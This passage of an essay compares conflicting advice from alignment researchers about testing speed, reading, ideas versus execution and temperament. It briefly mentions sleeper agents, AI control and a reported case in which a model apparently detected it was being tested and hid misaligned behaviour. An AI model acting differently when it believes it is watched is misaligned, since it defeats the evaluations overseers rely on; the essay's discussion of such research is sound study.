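When a test takes a day, a researcher who starts testing at once can expect a success 40 days before one who thinks first has finished thinking. When a test takes 90 days, thinking first saves more than three years. The better strategy changes only because the tests take longer, since the researcher's ability and the benefit of thinking are the same in both cases. The two strategies take the same expected time when a test takes 4.5 days.

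It may be optimistic to assume that one period of thought improves every later idea. If each idea needs its own 60 days, thinking first takes about 407 days with one-day tests and 1,000 days with 90-day tests. Both totals are higher than before, and thinking first is now faster only when each test takes more than 30 days. Perez's 16-hour experiments are still below the break-even point, and Benson-Tilsen's inquiries, which take months or years, are still above it.

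How quickly a question can be answered also affects how far to trust a mentor. If a mentor's hunch about an experiment is wrong, a student who can test it overnight loses a day. But a mistaken assumption about what the alignment problem is may never be tested, and Benson-Tilsen points out that the longer a key assumption stays wrong, the longer a researcher misses a whole space of investigation. So it makes sense that he worries more about deference than Perez and Nanda do.

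Quick tests also help people become better researchers. *A model of research skill*, an essay based partly on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, says that feedback seems to be worse in research than in programming or startups, which makes research harder to learn. Perez's collaborators avoid some of this difficulty because they get results almost every day. Perez thinks most people can become good or great by his criteria within 6 to 18 months, and says he was bad at implementing things quickly about six months into doing research. A beginner in conceptual work can't count on learning that fast just by trying things, though finding flaws in many proposals may be the closest substitute.

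### When nobody gets to see the answer

The calculation assumes that the researcher will recognise a success, which is fairly safe for some research and very doubtful for other research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a score, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they also have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, but they can run more experiments and sometimes use mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue until they come to a view.

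Carlsmith's clearest examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. He thinks people have made some progress in these areas but still disagree widely and persistently, so he considers thinking and arguing a weak check. He is mainly concerned with whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, but a human beginner judging their own idea has much the same problem.

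A weak check gives researchers another reason to think first, even when the check is quick. Suppose it passes every good idea but also passes 10% of the bad ones. If 5% of the ideas are good, only about 34% of those that pass will be good. If thinking first raises the share of good ideas to 15%, that figure rises to about 64%. An empirical researcher can often repeat the experiment to catch the mistakes, but it's harder to get an independent second check on an argument when the people who judge it share the same assumptions.

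An exchange under Christiano's essay shows how hard it can be to tell whether an argument has refuted an idea, even for researchers who understand the argument. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decided that a failure story was convincing enough to go back to looking for new methods. His example was iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for having AI assistants help people evaluate what an AI does. Shah recalled people raising a hard case for it in about 2016, asking how helpers who each know only one language could judge a translation. He thought a later, more general argument of Christiano's mostly restated that objection more clearly. Christiano replied that he had a low bar for failure stories and treated them as plausible until proven otherwise. But he also said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without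 too many big changes.

The line between the two kinds of research can move. Carlsmith says that as AI has become more capable, researchers can better test ideas that used to be more theoretical, including ideas about AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. He also warns that empirical work can become expensive. If ordinary pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) turned out to produce AIs that scheme against people, researchers might have to try many forms of it, which could soon require a great deal of computing power. An empirical researcher doing this would be much closer to the 90-day row of the table than to the one-day row.

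### Where Perez says his advice stops

Perez limits his own advice in a similar way. He says in the interview that his heavily experimental style is very useful "if experiments are very quick to run and highly informative". Sampling answers from a company's existing language model is a good example. He thinks the style is less useful in areas where other people have already found many of the easy results, such as defending image models against attacks.

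He also thinks this style suits conceptually heavy work less well. Besides model organisms, his example is AI control, research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert the safety measures. In such work, he says, "the uncertainty isn't empirical". A researcher may need to decide which demonstration would be scientifically interesting or would matter to policymakers. A week of thought might answer that, or a conversation with someone who knows policymakers well, but running more experiments won't.

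The sleeper agents project combined both habits, since Hubinger spent a week thinking before the team ran experiments. Survivorship bias doesn't easily explain why researchers would change their habits partway through a project. The change makes more sense if they first faced a question that experiments couldn't answer and then one that experiments could.

Perez's warning to junior researchers without a mentor also fits this account. A quick experiment can show whether a technique works, but not whether the direction is worth pursuing, and there may be no quick test for that. A mentor gives them a provisional answer. Without one, even beginners who run only quick experiments may have good reason to spend time on that question before starting.

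### The disagreement about reading

The kind of research that researchers do explains only part of the conflict, because even those who do the same kind of work give different advice about reading.

Suppose a month of reading would rule out half of the ideas that would fail. In the earlier example, each remaining idea would have about a 9.5% chance of working instead of 5%. With 90-day tests, the expected time to a success, including the month of reading, would fall from 1,800 days to about 975. With one-day tests, it would roughly double, from 20 days to about 40. So it would make sense for Perez to recommend little reading and for Wentworth to recommend a good deal. Benson-Tilsen, who expects answers to take months or years, should also recommend a lot, but he tells people to read very little.

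He does so because he thinks the alignment field has failed even to state its problems well. If he's right, a month of reading will rule out few bad ideas and may leave the reader with some bad assumptions. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth assumes that the existing writing is much more useful than that. How much effort it takes to test an idea doesn't settle which of them is right.

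Nanda's and Perez's advice is more similar, though Nanda puts more weight on the literature. He warns beginners not to spend months reading papers before writing any code, but he also thinks it's important to understand how a project fits into the existing literature. He has written *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, with notes on which parts of each paper to skim and which to engage with deeply.

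Nanda cares more about reading than Perez does, even though Nanda considers short feedback loops one of the big advantages of interpretability over other areas of machine learning, so the length of an experiment can't be the only factor. One possible reason is that interpretability results are easy to misread. Nanda often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation for the results that the authors didn't test. Someone who has read widely will probably think of more of these explanations, and ruling them out can take much longer than running the original experiment.

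## Whether the field lacks ideas or execution

Two advisers who agree about how long an experiment takes can still disagree about whether anyone should run it. One may think alignment has enough promising ideas and too few people carrying them out, while the other may think the ideas aren't good enough yet, so carrying them out faster won't help much. Perez had this disagreement with a reader in the comments under the transcript of his 2024 interview.

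### Perez and his critic

Perez said in the interview that working forward was probably underrated in a lot of alignment research. When he works this way, he picks a topic people have been discussing and tries a few things on a model. He writes up a day's worth of experiments and the motivation for them, shares the write-up, and uses the reactions to decide whether to continue. He didn't claim to have especially good intuitions about alignment, and said he was less opinionated than others about which areas matter.

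A commenter replied that they wouldn't point to Perez as an example of choosing good projects, though they didn't know him well. They described his method as working forward from "what seems quick and easy" while paying attention to whatever other people talk about. They expected this to produce publications reliably, but with "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway and the results were unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

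Perez replied with caveats that he said he should have included in the interview, the first of which was "Don't listen to my project selection advice if you don't like my research". He accepted that his approach was controversial on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, but said it was less so among people who study language models. He liked it partly because he thought some fairly promising agendas had too few people working on them. A researcher who executed quickly and well could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. But he said this was the wrong approach for anyone who found the existing agendas unpromising or thought they already got more work than they deserved. He guessed that the disagreement was partly about how much a lack of ideas, as opposed to a lack of execution, holds back alignment.

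The commenter's summary leaves out one of Perez's checks. He often writes a two-page proposal and sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects. At that stage, he says, the most relevant objection is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He has learned a lot from people at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who are good at making this objection. But the check probably wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks most of the field is wrong about what is important.

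### What a result adds

The commenter's charge is about counterfactual value, which is what a piece of work adds beyond what would have happened without it. A simple way to estimate it is

> value of the result × chance of success × chance that nobody else would have produced it in time

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects that take the same amount of work. The quick one is certain to give a result worth 10, but there's only a 10% chance that nobody else would have produced it, so it adds 1 on average. The ambitious one has only a 2% chance of success, but its result would be worth 100 and there's a 90% chance that nobody else would have produced it, so it adds 1.8 on average. The researcher should choose the ambitious project, even though it will almost certainly fail.

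The numbers are invented, and changing any of several of them reverses the order.

| Change in belief | Quick project adds | Ambitious project adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 |
| The quick result has a 20% chance of otherwise staying undone | 2 | 1.8 |
| The ambitious project has a 1% chance of success | 1 | 0.9 |
| The ambitious result is worth 50 | 1 | 0.9 |

Two thoughtful people could easily differ by this much, and experience wouldn't help them much, at least in estimating the chance of success. If 100 people tried projects like the ambitious one and all failed, that wouldn't be very surprising whether the true chance of success was 1% or 2%. It would happen 37% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second.

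It's somewhat easier to find out whether other people are about to produce the same result. Perez suggests talking for half an hour with any group that seems to be doing similar work. He says they almost always have a different problem or a different angle on it. If they've already made progress on exactly the same problem, he would join them or switch to another. He is pleased when another group takes on a great idea, because he can then work on something else.

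If his experience is typical, 10% is much too low for the quick project. But the field may learn roughly the same thing from two papers with different angles.

The chance also depends on how crowded an agenda is. Suppose an agenda contains 40 worthwhile experiments, each worth 10, and existing teams will get through ten of them in time. A newcomer who picks one at random has a 75% chance of picking one that would otherwise stay undone, which adds 7.5 on average. If the agenda contains only 12 such experiments, the chance drops to about 17% and the newcomer adds about 1.7, slightly less than the ambitious project. Both estimates are probably too high, because newcomers and established teams tend to notice the same easy experiments. This seems especially likely just after the release of a new model, when Perez tells all his collaborators to play with the new capabilities because so much is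 unexplored. Plenty of other people will be playing with them too.

Perez's reply better addresses the first half of the commenter's objection, that somebody else would have done the work, because this is less likely if good agendas are short of people. But the commenter also thought the results wouldn't matter much, and if the agenda is hopeless, doubling the work on it wouldn't change that.

### Dettmers on credit for ideas and execution

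In his reply, Perez recommends a blog post by the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) for thinking about when a researcher adds more by working on ideas and when by working on execution. Dettmers had fallen out with his master's adviser, who held that only the first person to publish an idea really matters. In the post, Dettmers asks who deserves credit for an idea's later impact, as distinct from credit for thinking of it.

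Dettmers imagines three people. The first has had every idea in deep learning but can explain them only to the second. The second has no ideas of their own but can explain the first person's to the whole world. The third can neither invent nor explain anything but is the only person who can make the ideas work in practice. Dettmers gives each a third of the credit because none of them would achieve anything without the other two.

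He then keeps the equal thirds but changes the number of people in each role. If one person has the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 and everyone else gets 1/3,000. If there is instead one implementer and 1,000 people in each of the other roles, the implementer gets 1/3. People in the role with the fewest people therefore get the most credit each.

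Both sides can accept this framework and still give opposite advice. Perez thinks that in many areas of alignment, people have discussed a topic for a while but nobody has turned it into an experiment. That looks like a field with many people who have ideas and very few who implement them. His critic could reply that almost none of those ideas would help, so people with good ideas are the scarce group. The framework doesn't specify whether to count everyone with ideas or only those whose ideas would help.

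Credit differs from counterfactual value. If three people are all indispensable, removing any one of them loses the entire result, so each has a counterfactual value of 100%, even though an equal split of the credit would give each a third. One of 1,000 implementers may have a counterfactual value of zero if the other 999 would have done the same work.

Rein Halbersma, commenting on Dettmers's post, suggested using the Shapley value from game theory instead. It averages how much each person adds on joining a project, over every order in which people could join. Suppose one communicator and one implementer are enough, and the people within each group are interchangeable. Then the person with the ideas gets about 99.85% of the credit instead of a third, because they add all of the project's value unless they join before all the communicators or all the implementers. Dettmers arrives at a third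 by assuming that all 1,000 implementers contribute equal value. His critic's complaint about Perez is, in effect, that researchers who work forward are replaceable in this way.

Dettmers also considers people who connect others. In his example, one person has all the ideas but can explain them only to a second person, who can pass them on only to a third, who can explain them to the world. He scores the three with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links. The person in the middle gets about 43% of the credit, the person with the ideas 34%, and the one who tells the world 23%. The exact figures come from an invented network, but they suggest a better defence of Perez than speed alone. Someone who turns a much-discussed idea into a first experiment may be the missing link, even if the idea was someone else's and the experiment took an afternoon.

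### What each side thinks is missing

Wentworth argues that the field lacks ideas because alignment is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, involving technology that nobody has invented. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he says that people in the field are "pretty sure" its current ways of framing the problem aren't enough. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he says that the most common failure among alignment researchers, by far, is looking for clever ways to avoid the hard parts. Most often, they propose leaving those parts to some future AI and "just" trying to align that AI. If he is right, adding another capable person to an existing agenda will usually achieve little.

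But Wentworth doesn't think newcomers can add something new just by aiming high. He quotes the researcher Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try to go where nobody else has gone end up going in the most obvious direction, along with everybody else. So the calculation's 90% chance that an ambitious result would otherwise stay undone may be far too high.

Wentworth's remedy is to combine kinds of knowledge that others in the field lack. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warns that someone may well have already pursued an idea built from the field's usual tools, such as programming and some experience of machine learning. So he and Perez's critic apply the same test to opposite kinds of work, and some conceptual projects fail it too.

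Benson-Tilsen is more pessimistic. He suggests that most of today's leading research is like sketching the moon with the naked eye when the goal is to get there. If he's right, this research contributes almost nothing to the goal, so it doesn't matter how much of it people do or whether someone else would have done it.

The comparison states his view vividly but gives little reason to believe it, and the history of astronomy partly counts against it. Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets with the naked eye in the late sixteenth century, and Johannes Kepler used the measurements to work out their orbits. Isaac Newton's theory explained those orbits, and engineers used it to send people to the moon. Careful observation mattered even though the observers couldn't have designed a rocket. Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that this took nearly four centuries and also required Kepler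 and Newton.

Perez's own examples suggest that ideas and execution aren't sharply distinct. He was once making tests of whether language models would say they seek power. He wrote some by hand and got others from a company that hires people to write them, but each round took about a week. Eventually he felt the task should be much easier, and told his collaborators on a Friday that he would get language models to write the tests that weekend. By the end of the weekend he had working tests, and the method could produce hundreds. He then dropped his main project to work on this one.

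Something similar had happened when he was an intern at DeepMind. He was searching huge collections of Google queries for hard questions that nobody could answer, but found most queries too factual. A colleague suggested generating the questions with a language model. That worked so well that the project changed direction and became a paper on using language models to find ways to make other models misbehave.

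In both cases the useful idea came from struggling with a tedious task, and a researcher who had avoided the task might never have thought of it. But these are ideas about method, and Wentworth is asking for new ways to understand the problem. Perez also says the idea of generating the questions sounds obvious now, which makes it likely that someone else would soon have had it.

People outside alignment argue about this too. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains that machine learning has split into engineering that chases benchmark scores and idealised theory that often fails to apply to modern systems. He proposes that researchers value an idea for the patterns of behaviour it predicts in modern models, and design experiments to look for those patterns rather than to top a leaderboard. He puts ideas first, as Wentworth does,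 but would test them on the kind of system Perez works with.

### Nanda's change of direction

In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided that it had lacked a way to tell whether its ideas were useful. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For the first half of that year, the researchers tried to improve scores such as how well these parts could reconstruct the original activity. Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this.

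Then researchers started asking what the technique could do. They found it pretty good for generating unexpected hypotheses about what was going on in a model, but much simpler methods did better when they already knew which concept they were looking for.

A case at Anthropic also impressed Nanda. Researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. They compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. This seemed to stop the model from detecting the tests, so they could resume looking for misalignment. Nanda stresses that the method was crude and, in his view, owed nothing to interpretability researchers' long-held ambition to reverse-engineer models almost completely.

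His team now starts from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that they expect to track the goal. They may also start by exploring whatever seems interesting in a promising setting. But after about two weeks they look for an objective task that would show whether they've found anything true and useful, and if they can't find one, they try something else.

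Nanda's approach combines Wentworth's starting point with Perez's pace. He works backward from a goal and keeps only projects he thinks are on the critical path to AGI going well, but he also drops anything his team can't study empirically on current models. Benson-Tilsen would presumably say that this filter removes the most important problems. Nanda argues that researchers fool themselves very easily without an objective test, and that better models have greatly increased the number of questions they can study. Which of them is right depends on whether success on the proxies will carry over to much more capable systems. The 2024 experience can't settle that, because the team judged its work by tasks on the models of the time.

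### Who counts as qualified to advise

Disagreements about what is scarce also affect whose advice people take seriously. Perez's critic saw the title of the interview and doubted him as an adviser on choosing projects before getting to any of his arguments. Someone who admires Perez's papers would see the same title and expect to learn from an expert.

Newcomers need some idea of what good research looks like before they can choose an adviser, but many of them read guides to get that idea. Perez's advice to ignore him if they don't like his research is honest, but it mainly helps people who already have an opinion.

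A publication record won't settle the matter either, because even the critic predicted that Perez's method would reliably lead to widely discussed papers. It would be more informative to know whether other groups were close to the same results, and whether those results changed anyone's plans.

Readers also need to know which method produced the work they admire. In his reply, Perez gives the sleeper agents paper as an example of working backward, so being impressed by that paper is not a good reason to take his advice to work forward.

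The problem is smaller for advice that doesn't depend on the choice of project. The critic's complaint was explicitly about Perez's skill in choosing projects. Someone who agrees with the critic could still learn from Perez how to test a technique with little effort, then use that method on a problem Wentworth would approve of.

### When AI agents do the engineering

AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) now do some of the work that Perez's guide rates highly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used the model Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers. Each researcher looked for ways to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time in another model by training it further. The ten kinds included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and sycophancy (telling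 users what they want to hear).

The methods the agents found significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits of behaviour over longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because researchers could measure success with existing benchmarks. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as how people can oversee an AI that knows more than they do. So the study is most relevant to what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. Someone whose main strength is quickly improving a safety score now has less reason to think the work would go undone without them. The study doesn't give the same reason for doubt to people working on problems without a good score.

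Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much less well-defined problems. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

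Two papers are weak evidence about how often agents fail. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The graders also had their own answers in mind, which may have made them stricter. But doing all the engineering wasn't enough, which is evidence against the view that research mostly requires fast implementation.

Neither study shows that fast implementation has become worthless. Suppose agents let a researcher finish five quick projects in the time that one used to take. If each still had a 10% chance of not being done by anyone else, the five would together add five times as much as the one did. But other researchers have agents too, and if that lowered the chance to 2%, the five would together add only as much as the one did before.

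Perez gives implementation speed the most weight when he judges junior collaborators, and these two studies suggest that the kind of speed now matters. Agents can increasingly code quickly, but the studies give less reason to expect them to replace someone who quickly works out what a result means and which question to ask next.

Easier engineering doesn't prove Wentworth right either. It may make good questions scarcer relative to engineering, but neither study tested whether new concepts would solve alignment. The agents in the first study also found methods that worked, so they can supply at least some ideas once a person has defined the goal and how to measure it.

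### Beliefs that suit the adviser

Researchers' beliefs about whether the field lacks ideas or execution explain fairly well why they disagree about choosing a problem. But those beliefs don't explain why Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen disagree about reading, since both think the field lacks the right concepts.

It's also possible that the advice comes first and shapes the belief about what the field lacks. Someone who is good at running experiments will notice the experiments nobody has run, while someone who enjoys building theories from scratch will notice how confused everyone's concepts are. When Perez explains in the interview why he so often encourages people to run experiments, he begins by saying "My style is just very empirical". Wentworth says that having to set one's own agenda will be a very big upside for the sort of person he is writing for. Each recommends work he already liked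 doing, though both may be right about what the field needs.

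## Differences in temperament between researchers

Perez likes running experiments, and Wentworth likes setting his own agenda. Researchers may differ in fairly stable traits, such as tolerance of risk, isolation and long uncertainty, or preference for detail or overview. If they do their best work in ways that suit those traits, and recommend what suited them, two advisers could each accurately describe what worked for them and still contradict each other. For both recommendations to be right, the best method must also depend on the reader's traits, which is a much stronger claim.

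### Temperament in the guides

Wentworth is writing for people who are excited to forge their own path, and he says they probably aren't aiming for minor contributions. Steven Byrnes, who later became a full-time alignment researcher, replied in a comment that he had been aiming for exactly that.

Byrnes took up alignment around March 2019 as his fourth long-term internet hobby, alongside a full-time job and children. He thought he might eventually be able to write helpful comments on other people's blog posts. He began by giving an introductory talk about the field to one audience, and tried unsuccessfully to give it to another. His first original ideas turned out to be bad, but he then had others and blogged about them for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected his application, but it reached another funder. He kept his job until he had the new income.

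Byrnes and Wentworth both became independent researchers funded by grants, but Wentworth quit his job first, while Byrnes treated the work as a hobby until he was paid for it. Byrnes attributes some of this difference to temperament. He says he could never look in the mirror and announce that he was aiming for a major contribution, and he tells readers who couldn't either, "don't let John [Wentworth] scare you off".

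Byrnes is unusually helpful because he describes his temperament separately from his advice. With most guides, a reader can only guess the adviser's temperament from the advice, so using temperament to explain the advice is circular and could "explain" any contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen allows for temperament more than his confident tone suggests. He says the few people who do real alignment research have "pretty varied ways of working", and that some readers may not be cut out for it. He would rather those readers openly decline the sacrifices involved than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves it addresses the hard problems. But he tells everyone to alternate between details and the big picture, even though many people clearly prefer one.

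### Older descriptions of scientific types

Scientists have long sorted each other into types. In *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, Henri Poincaré (1905) described logicians, who advance step by step, and intuitive mathematicians, who advance quickly but sometimes precariously. One logician needed several pages to prove that an angle can always be divided into equal parts. When the intuitive Felix Klein was asked whether a certain function existed on an abstract surface, he imagined a metal surface connected to a battery and argued that the current had to flow.

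Poincaré thought that mathematicians were born with their style and kept it whatever they worked on. He wrote that "the method is not imposed by the matter treated." If the same is true in alignment, a researcher who moved between empirical and conceptual work would keep the same habits, so the difference between the two kinds of work explains less of the conflicting advice than it seems to. The few known cases don't fit this well, since Perez and Hubinger have both changed their habits to suit a project.

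Poincaré's essay also gives a reason not to infer temperament from published writing. He says that nearly all the mathematicians of antiquity look intuitive to modern readers, but only because readers now demand more rigour. Sophus Lie thought in pictures, which was obvious to anyone who talked to him but not from his books.

In *Dionysians and Apollonians*, a 1972 letter to the journal *Science*, the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi divided researchers into Apollonians, who perfect established lines of research, and Dionysians, who rely on intuition and are more likely to open up new ones. He complained that grants favour Apollonians, because they can say in advance what they will do. He called himself a Dionysian and often went home from the laboratory not knowing what he would do the next day. For years he filled his applications with plans he knew he wouldn't follow, and funders always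 accepted them. When he could finally write honest applications, funders rejected them. He was arguing for money for people like himself, but his story shows why a successful researcher's written plan may be a poor guide to how they work.

In *Birds and Frogs* (2009), Freeman Dyson divided mathematicians into birds, who look across the whole field for unifying concepts, and frogs, who solve problems one at a time and enjoy the details. He considered himself a frog and thought mathematics needed both.

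These pairs differ enough that they are hard to treat as one trait. When Perez tries an idea on a model before he knows what the idea is good for, he sounds like a Dionysian, but he is also working like a frog, on one small question. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2009), in *Opinion 95*, replied to Dyson that mathematics most needed "beavers", his name for people who build the infrastructure for computer mathematics. *Three Intellectual Temperaments*, a draft essay on the forum LessWrong, offers as speculation that beavers respond best to a stream of immediate feedback, which would suit Perez's style of research very well. It also quotes Gian-Carlo Rota, who divided mathematicians into problem solvers and theorizers but thought most were a mixture.

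Dyson's own history makes it hard to tell temperament from training. When he was 17, the mathematician Abram Besicovitch, a frog, became his supervisor, and Dyson says this left him "permanently imprinted" with Besicovitch's style. A few years later, Hermann Weyl welcomed him to Princeton hoping he would be a bird, but Dyson says he "remained obstinately a frog". If a student of Nanda's went on to recommend two-week sprints, it would be just as hard to tell whether the preference came from the student's temperament or from Nanda's training.

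### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have tried to measure these differences with personality tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies. Gwern's *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists* quotes Feist's later summary of the 26 studies that compared scientists with other people. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* lists some of the differences between more and less creative scientists. The numbers are differences between group averages, in standard deviations.

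| Comparison | Conscientiousness | Openness to experience | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists against non-scientists | about 0.5 higher | 0.30 lower | 0.26 lower |
| More against less creative scientists | (not listed) | 0.31 higher | 0.39 higher |

Scientists were a little less open and less extraverted than other people, but the more creative scientists were more open and more extraverted than the less creative ones. So studying what scientists have in common could give the wrong idea of what distinguishes the more creative ones.

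The differences are also small compared with the variation inside each group. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen creative scientist is more open than a randomly chosen less creative one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

There is better evidence that the traits last. Feist found that those that distinguish creative people appear to be stable over time. Gwern also quotes Feist on a 44-year study he ran with Frank Barron, in which observers rated people's intellect and potential at age 27. Together with two personality measures, these ratings explained a little over a third of the variation in creative achievement by age 72. The personality measures contributed a lot for so few test scores, adding as much as 20 percentage points to the variation that the ratings explained.

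These results may not carry over to alignment researchers. Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* that the earlier findings come largely from twentieth-century scientists, and they call for tests on people other than older white men.

A bigger problem is that these studies compare people rather than the methods a guide would recommend. In a study of 568 biologists, chemists and physicists excerpted by Gwern, the strongest predictor of how much they published was the need to concentrate intensively on their work for long periods. A reader who lacks that need can't tell from the study whether to work differently or practise concentrating.

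### When different people need different advice

Suppose researchers are either quick experimenters or slow thinkers, and either type can work mainly by testing ideas or mainly by long reflection. The scores below are invented and stand for the value of a person's work.

| | Testing | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Quick experimenters | 8 | 4 |
| Slow thinkers | 5 | 7 |

Here the advice should differ, because each method is better for a different type of person. Psychologists call this pattern a crossover interaction. The next example changes only the slow thinkers' scores.

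| | Testing | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Quick experimenters | 8 | 4 |
| Slow thinkers | 6 | 5 |

Slow thinkers still differ a lot from quick experimenters, and they gain much less from testing. But everyone does better by testing, so the same advice serves both.

It's difficult to tell which table is closer to the truth by observing experienced researchers. If they all work the way they prefer, quick experimenters test and slow thinkers reflect, scoring 8 and 7 in the first table and 8 and 5 in the second. The testers do better in both tables, and an observer never sees how the slow thinkers would have done by testing. In the first table, a slow thinker who copied the testers would drop from 7 to 5.

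Even when there is a crossover, a reader has to know their own type fairly reliably to benefit from it. Suppose the first table is right and there are equally many people of each type. If everyone tests, the average score is 6.5. If everyone uses the method that suits them, it is 7.5, but if everyone uses the wrong one, it is 4.5. If a share *a* of people identify their type correctly, whichever type they are, the average is

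> 7.5*a* + 4.5(1 − *a*) = 4.5 + 3*a*

The share of people identified correctly, *a*, must be more than two-thirds for this to be better than telling everyone to test. A personality trait on which the two types differed by half a standard deviation would identify only about 60% correctly. To reach two-thirds, the types would have to differ by about 0.86 standard deviations.

Research on learning styles gives reason for caution here. Many teachers believe that students have different learning styles, such as learning best from pictures or from words. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) describes the evidence needed to justify teaching these students differently. An experiment would have to divide students by learning style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The best method for one group would have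 to differ from the best method for another.

Pashler and colleagues found "virtually no evidence" of this pattern in an enormous literature. The best candidate was a study of a summer psychology course at Yale for gifted high school students, who did better on two of three kinds of assessment if the teaching matched their strongest ability. But the analysis used only about a third of the students tested and left out some unusual scores for unspecified reasons.

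Other experiments with the right design found no benefit from matching. In one, people took a computer-based electronics lesson with extra help as either text or diagrams. The experimenters tried nearly 20 ways of separating verbal learners from visual ones, and none showed that the two groups should get different help. People's preferences were also barely related to their measured abilities. If the same is true of research, newcomers who enjoy long reflection can't conclude that they are good at it.

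Stable preferences don't show that people need different methods. Nobody disputes that students have preferences about how they are taught, but teachers had widely adopted practices based on them without evidence that matching teaching to preference improves learning. In their review of learning styles, Pashler and colleagues stress that many versions of the idea hadn't been tested, so the review doesn't show that temperament never matters.

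One personality difference may affect how much someone should rely on a mentor, though the evidence is modest. Students who believe that success depends mainly on their own actions seem to do better with less guidance, while those who believe it depends on outside forces may do better with more. In one experiment, 102 prospective teachers studied geometry for two weeks, and the predicted pattern was only marginally significant. Studying geometry for two weeks is very different from choosing a research agenda, but if the pattern held for researchers, Benson-Tilsen's advice to defer as little as possible could suit some people and Nanda's advice to lean on a mentor could suit others.

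The experiments that Pashler and colleagues reviewed were on students and trainees. The personality studies of scientists didn't assign anyone to a way of working, so they can't show which temperaments suit which approach. A training programme could test this by measuring newcomers' temperaments, randomly assigning them to short sprints or one long inquiry on the same kind of problem, and having the results graded by people who don't know which approach each newcomer used.

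Comparing the methods would require many newcomers. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 3 points, the programme would need about 35 slow thinkers on each method for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point advantage in the first table. Conceptual work would also be harder to grade.

### Circumstances and skills that look like temperament

Some apparent differences in temperament are differences in financial security. A commenter under Wentworth's guide had just resigned with about three years of savings and said that trying AI safety research still felt like "a huge gamble". That reaction probably reflects temperament, since few people have more savings to fall back on. Another commenter advised caution for anyone without enough of a safety net to take the financial risk. A newcomer in that position might turn down independent research however much they enjoyed risk.

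Byrnes's route is harder to classify. He says he doubts his own abilities, but he also had a job and children to consider, and he couldn't work at an organisation because he didn't want to move to another city. Someone with the same temperament but no children, living near a research institute, might have applied for a job there in 2019. So his route won't necessarily fit a reader who shares his self-doubt, and might still work well for a confident reader with a mortgage.

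Skill, which can change with practice, is even easier to mistake for temperament. The "slow thinkers" in the first table might not have learned to write code quickly. If a year of practice raised their score for testing from 5 to 8, testing would become the better method for them too, and advice to stick with reflection would have kept them from finding out. Perez estimates that most people take 6 to 18 months to become good by his criteria, which suggests that such gains are common.

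Pashler and colleagues consider it undeniable that the best way to teach someone depends partly on what they already know. There is good evidence that this difference between people matters, and it changes as they learn. A beginner and an expert with the same personality may need opposite advice, and so may the same person two years apart.

Researchers can try both ways of working and compare them, but a trial of a few months mostly measures skills they already have. Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks to a commenter who had planned an eight-week trial of alignment research, partly because it takes time to get going. But Perez was still bad at fast experimental work after six months, so after 16 weeks he could easily have concluded that it didn't suit him.

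## Advice written to correct the mistakes of a particular audience

Two advisers can agree completely about how to do research and still publish opposite advice. People who write guides are often correcting a mistake they have watched newcomers make. They tend to leave out whatever the newcomers around them already get right. They may also leave out how much of something they consider right, because their intended readers only need to know whether to do more or less of it.

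### One optimum, two guides

Suppose two mentors both think newcomers should spend 25% of their time reading. The first mentor's students spend 60%, so in her published guide she tells newcomers to read less. The second mentor's students spend 5%, so he tells newcomers to read more. Both are right about their own students, and their advice conflicts even though they agree on how much newcomers should read.

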